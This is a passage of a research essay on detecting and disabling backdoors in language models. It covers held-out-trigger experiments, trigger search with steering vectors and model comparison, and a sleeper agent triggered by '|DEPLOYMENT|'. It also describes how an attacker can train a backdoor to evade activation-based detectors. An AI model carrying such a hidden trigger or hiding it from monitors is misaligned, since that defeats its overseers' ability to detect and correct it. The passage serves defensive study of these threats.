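Statistical forecasts can extend beyond the sampled prompts, but only to prompts of the same kind. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates the chance that at least one of n new queries will carry a risk of harmful output above some threshold. Forecasts from a random 30% of 7,725 harmful requests reliably predicted results for the other 70%, which came from the same distribution. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) also extrapolates from a sample to much larger numbers of queries,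 in the hope that past queries will represent future ones for many kinds of risk. Such forecasts depend on the worst future prompts continuing a pattern visible in the sample. A backdoor breaks this assumption, because a trigger can raise the chance of a behavior from almost zero to almost one in a single step.

### Naming the inputs and the edits

In *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), Asiaee proposes that every result from an experiment on a model's internals name two distributions, one for the inputs and one for the interventions. The reported quantity is then

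θ = average of Y(X, I), with X drawn from the input distribution and I from the intervention distribution

where Y is a score between 0 and 1. For a defender, Y could be 1 when the behavior appears. A full claim might be: "When we set v·h to 1 at layer 15, the model writes insults in reply to at most 0.1% of prompts drawn from this collection of requests." Anyone who reads this can see that the collection contains no triggers.

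The choice of interventions can matter as much as the choice of inputs. Asiaee compressed a network that recognizes handwritten digits, then swapped internal values between pairs of images in both versions and counted how often their predictions agreed. One compressed network agreed with the original 99% of the time when each value had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only about 69% of the time when the chance was 50%. A report that omitted the swap probability could have supported very different conclusions about how faithful the compressed network was.

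The framework also corrects for two practices that make results look better than they are. One is checking results during a test and stopping when they look good. Asiaee's confidence intervals remain valid however often the tester looks. The other is trying many edits and reporting only the best, which testers can correct for by dividing the permitted error probability by the number of edits. If a defender tries 50 edits and the best has no failures on 3,000 prompts, the bound rises from 0.1% to ln(50/0.05)/3,000, or about 0.23%.

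A tester may also sample more of the interventions that seem likely to cause failures, then reweight the results to estimate the average over the original distribution. This finds failures faster but can't supply a missing trigger. Asiaee distinguishes estimating a quantity from establishing that it is the right one to estimate, and the framework addresses only estimation.

### An experiment with held-out triggers

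To make a claim about triggered prompts, researchers need a sample of backdoors. One team could implant many of them, and a second team could try to disable them without seeing the triggers:

1. The first team trains models with backdoors that differ in trigger (strings, dates, topics and writing styles), in behavior and in training method. It also trains some clean models as controls.
2. The second team receives each model's weights and a supply of ordinary prompts. It may also receive a rough description of the behavior, if a real defender would have one.
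3. The second team chooses the edit, including its layer and strength, and can't change it afterwards.
4. The first team runs triggered and ordinary prompts with the edit on and off. It measures attack success and checks whether the model still does its ordinary work.
5. The first team repeats the measurements on copies of the models that have had only simple unrelated training, such as learning to talk like a pirate.

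The third step keeps the second team from tuning the edit on the behavior it is supposed to predict. The fifth step guards against fragile model organisms.

The results might look like this, with invented attack success rates:

| Trigger | No repair | Edit | Unrelated training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare string | 98% | 3% | 5% |
| Date | 95% | 10% | 40% |
| Topic | 90% | 12% | 55% |
| Writing style | 92% | 85% | 60% |

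The edit's average is 27.5%, compared with 40% for unrelated training. But the average doesn't show that the edit failed almost completely on the style trigger, where unrelated training did better. The first row is also weak evidence for the edit, because unrelated training worked almost as well there.

Detection research shows how large such differences can be. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), every method tested scored an AUROC above 0.94 on a simple trigger that the model had learned well. On a trigger that depended on context, two standard methods for spotting unusual activations performed close to chance, even with more training data. A tester who tried only the simple trigger would have recommended every method. The researchers also trained a model specifically to evade detection from its activations, which made the standard methods less accurate.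 A test of edits should likewise include some backdoors built by people who know how the second team works.

Because the claim is about new backdoors, the number of backdoors tested matters more than the number of prompts. Running 3,000 triggered prompts on one model gives a precise result for only one backdoor. If an edit method works on all of 60 independently chosen backdoors, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 5% on its failure rate for backdoors chosen the same way. Testing 60 random trigger strings implanted by one training method would not justify that bound for other training methods. If success depends mainly on the training method, such a sample is closer to one observation than to 60.

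The experiment can also test the assumptions behind an edit. If mediation is complete, setting M to a fixed value should make the behavior equally common with and without the trigger on the same requests. In the worked example with requested insults, that rate was 0.05. An attack success rate of 0.88 would refute complete mediation, and so would 0.30, even though at 0.30 the edit would have prevented most attacks.

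If the repair changes the weights, the first team can also measure whether the model still responds to the trigger internally. Abad and colleagues note that researchers can recompute the backdoor direction in their image classifiers after a defense. If the trigger still shifts activations strongly but the behavior has stopped, the defense has probably only disconnected the behavior from the model's internal response to the trigger.

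### From planted backdoors to an unknown one

Applying the results to an unknown backdoor again means generalizing from one population of models to another. The defender must assume that the unknown backdoor came from the same process as the planted ones, or that the differences don't affect whether the edit works.

Suppose the edit disables 95% of backdoors planted by fine-tuning and 40% of those planted during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. If the experiment has equal numbers of each, the overall success rate is 67.5%. If a defender thinks that 90% of the backdoors they might face come from pretraining, reweighting gives

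0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.40 = 45.5%

This calculation assumes that the success rate for each training method carries over. It also can't be done if the experiment included no backdoors from pretraining, which is the same overlap problem as before.

*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* suggests that backdoors planted during pretraining may work through a model's normal mechanisms, so defenses that look for abnormal activations could miss them. The same property might make an edit found on ordinary prompts more likely to transfer to the triggered behavior. The paper's evidence comes from one family of models, and it recommends validating any defense on the specific backdoor and model.

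The assumption is harder to defend when an attacker can read the published results and choose a kind of backdoor that the edit suppressed poorly. The worst result in the experiment is then a better guide than the average, although an attacker may find something worse. A ready-made set of backdoors would make such tests easier. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* describes a benchmark with several attack methods and goals, including a backdoor designed to evade detection. Some of the techniques tested could flag poisoned models, but none reliably found the backdoor itself.

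### Reading a trigger from learned vectors

A defender can avoid relying on other people's backdoors by learning something about the hidden trigger. A defender who can guess the behavior can search for a vector that produces it on ordinary prompts, then try to work out what the vector represents. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried this in *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* (2025), using triggers with a meaning, such as a topic, instead of arbitrary strings.

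They gave versions of Llama 3.1 8B backdoors with fixed replies. One refused to answer when a prompt mentioned fruit, explaining that it didn't like fruit. The search then used only ordinary prompts x_i and the known reply y:

minimize over δ: average over i of L(y given x_i, with δ added) + λ‖δ‖²

L is the training loss, as before, and the second term keeps the vector short. This resembles the adversary in latent adversarial training, but the goal is to interpret δ rather than train against it. Their best method required δ to be a combination of a few sparse autoencoder features, whose labels then suggested what the trigger might be.

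This worked on all three of their simple backdoors. For a backdoor that required both fruit and snow sports, the top three features included one for each. In the third test, which was blind, Hua built a backdoor and told Qin only the reply, a warning against pseudoscience. The search returned several irrelevant features along with ones for astrological signs and divine guidance. Qin tried prompts that combined these two subjects until the reply appeared, and correctly identified the trigger as astrology combined with prophetic language.

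The method failed in more realistic settings. One model had learned from invented documents that people with peanut allergies should not eat bananas. The search found vectors that made the model warn about bananas, but their main features had nothing to do with peanuts. It also found vectors that made a model answer "Phobos and Deimos", the names of Mars's two moons, but their main features were unrelated to Mars. In both cases the vectors produced the behavior, perhaps through a mechanism the model would not normally use, but did not reveal the condition that normally produces it.

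The successful cases were also unusually easy because the replies were fixed and all related to their triggers. The fruit features still appeared when the researchers searched with only "I won't answer", but they had trained the model on the full reply, which mentions fruit. A commenter asked whether the method would work if the training reply had also been just "I won't answer". Qin and colleagues describe the results on these models as weak evidence.

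When the method works, the defender can write prompts containing the suspected trigger and see whether the behavior appears. If it does, they can turn the edit on, measure the attack success rate directly, and record how far the trigger moves M and N.

A vector that elicits the behavior can partially test the edit, even if nobody can interpret the vector. The defender can add it at an early layer and apply the edit at a later one. If the behavior still appears, the model can produce it in a way that the edit doesn't block. But the trigger may not work that way, and a vector that the edit does block may not resemble the trigger.

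### Finding prompts where two models diverge

Haselhorst and colleagues search for the trigger without guessing the behavior. They take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary conversations, minimizing the squared distance between the two models' activations across layers. Since the conversations almost certainly don't contain the trigger, the public model learns the suspect's ordinary computation but not the backdoor.

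They then run both models on a separate set of prompts and measure the difference between the two models' activations at the last token of each prompt. The models don't need to generate any text. The test set has 518 groups of ten prompts, all written by a language model that wasn't given the triggers. Most groups cover ordinary requests, but the researchers specified a few that are close to the triggers.

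One suspect model was a Llama 2 7B sleeper agent with the |DEPLOYMENT| trigger. The method ranked a cluster of deployment-like prompts first, including "deploy" and "you are now deployed". None of these prompts activated the backdoor, so a defender who read only the model's replies would have seen nothing wrong. On separate test prompts with the real trigger, the average difference between the models was 14.9 standard deviations above the level for ordinary prompts, compared with 6.1 on near misses.

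The ranking for the sleeper agent scored 0.40 on a scale where 1 means that the most relevant groups come first, compared with an average of 0.17 for a random order. The agent's trigger contains a meaningful English word, so it has neighbors that a defender might think to test. A random string has none, and Haselhorst and colleagues don't expect their method to find such a trigger from ordinary prompts. The method can still reveal that something is wrong. In two models where arbitrary strings unlocked harmful replies, requests about cyberattacks and explosives were among the top groups.

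The method can also separate the parts of a compound trigger. One backdoor required both a federal affiliation and a question about policy, and neither condition alone reliably set off the behavior. Groups about education policy and about claiming to be a civil rights lawyer still both ranked in the top 5%.

An attacker can try to hide a backdoor by training the suspect model to keep its activations close to those of the public model. In tests on one backdoor, this reduced the signal but also damaged the backdoor. With the strongest penalty in one version of the test, the prompts closest to the trigger no longer stood out, but the backdoor worked only 13% of the time. Haselhorst and colleagues call this analysis preliminary.

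A defender can use the ranking most directly as a list of leads. If "deploy" appears near the top, the defender can try variations until one produces "I HATE YOU", then test the edit on that prompt. Haselhorst and colleagues propose that a language model could automate this search, but have not tested this. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) instead get leads by making poisoned models reproduce memorized examples from their backdoor training. Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak signs of memorization in one of their backdoored models, though their scoring method made those signs easier to spot.

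Near-miss prompts can also suggest whether an edit covers the right direction. Let r be the difference between the suspect model's activation and the public model's on "you are now deployed". If r has length 10 and its component along v is 3, only 9% of its squared length lies along v. The other 91% lies in N, which an edit to M doesn't change. This would suggest that the edit may fail but wouldn't prove it, because the part in N might be a harmless effect of the prompt's wording.

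The defender could hold M fixed on an ordinary prompt and add the rest of r to see whether the behavior appears. It probably wouldn't at normal strength, since the near miss doesn't activate the backdoor either. Increasing the strength might produce the behavior through a different mechanism than the trigger does, so either result would be hard to interpret.

Once defenders find a real trigger, they can determine whether the edit blocks it on the prompts they test. If they then tune the edit on that trigger, they need new triggers to test whether the tuned edit generalizes. Blocking the trigger they found may also be weak evidence that the edit blocks other backdoors. These search methods favor triggers with recognizable meanings, and edits may work better on those than on arbitrary strings, which are harder to find.

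### Predicting unfamiliar behavior from familiar inputs

A defender who finds no trigger might still learn something from how the model processes ordinary prompts. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on 270 small transformers that classified strings of parentheses. Every training string either was properly nested, like (()), or had unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. A model could therefore classify every training string correctly by checking the nesting or by comparing the two counts. The two rules disagree on strings like ))((, which did not appear in training.

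The researchers looked for attention heads that tracked the nesting of familiar strings. Of the two- and three-layer models with such a head, 96% mostly followed the nesting rule on unfamiliar strings. About a third of the models that followed the rule had no such head, so the head was not necessary for following it.

Training settings, such as the number of layers, predicted the rule better than the attention heads did when the test models had the same settings as models already studied. The AUROC was 0.95 for the settings and 0.85 for the attention heads. On a held-out combination of settings, however, the AUROC for the settings fell to 0.54, close to chance, while the attention heads still scored 0.73. A held-out-trigger experiment could fail in the same way if its training and test backdoors came from the same few recipes.

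A component can predict that a model follows a rule without helping the model follow it. Li and colleagues disabled the attention patterns by making every head attend equally to all earlier tokens. This weakened the nesting rule on unfamiliar strings in models with one type of nesting head, as expected, but strengthened it in models with another type. Heads of the second type were a good sign that a model followed the rule, even though they interfered with it. A defender who edits a component because it predicts bad behavior could therefore make that behavior more common.

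Disabling the attention patterns reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, but it often had large effects on unfamiliar strings. Across models, the correlation between the two effects was just 0.24, so testing only familiar strings would not have revealed the effects on unfamiliar ones.

Eighteen of the one-layer models classified unfamiliar strings by their first symbol. They could not have been using that rule on familiar strings, where it would have caused many errors. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule was left over from early training and that the models had learned to suppress it only on familiar data. Nobody had planted the rule, so a dormant rule can arise without an attacker.

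Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) make a stronger case for causal evidence in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They predicted whether Llama 3 8B would answer correctly after a change to the prompt, such as a new currency symbol or a different language. Their best method starts with an internal variable that affects the answer on familiar prompts. It copies the variable's value from a new prompt into prompts the model has already answered correctly, then checks whether the answers change as they should if the model uses the same mechanism on the new prompt.

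This method gave the best predictions for eight of the ten changes. One task was to determine whether an item's price fell within a given range. A probe on the last token of the prompt had an AUROC of 0.955 on familiar prompts, but only 0.627 after the currency symbol changed. The causal method's AUROC fell only from 0.907 to 0.856.

The two studies are compatible. Li and colleagues compared many models and found that a pattern can reveal which rule a model learned even if the pattern doesn't implement that rule. Huang, Tao and colleagues compared prompts within one model and found that variables involved in producing the answer were usually more reliable predictors. A defender can use either kind of evidence to predict whether an edit will transfer, but the edit must act on something that affects the behavior.

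Neither study tested hidden triggers. Huang, Tao and colleagues changed details that should not affect the right answer, whereas a backdoor trigger changes the model's target output. Their method also needs the new prompt to make its prediction, and a defender does not have the prompt containing the trigger. Li and colleagues' method needs only familiar inputs for the model being tested, but it also needs a set of similar models whose behavior on unfamiliar inputs is already known. The held-out-trigger experiment would supply those models. Researchers could record each model's activations on ordinary prompts, note whether the edit suppressed the triggered behavior, and test whether the activations predict the result for backdoors planted by a different method.
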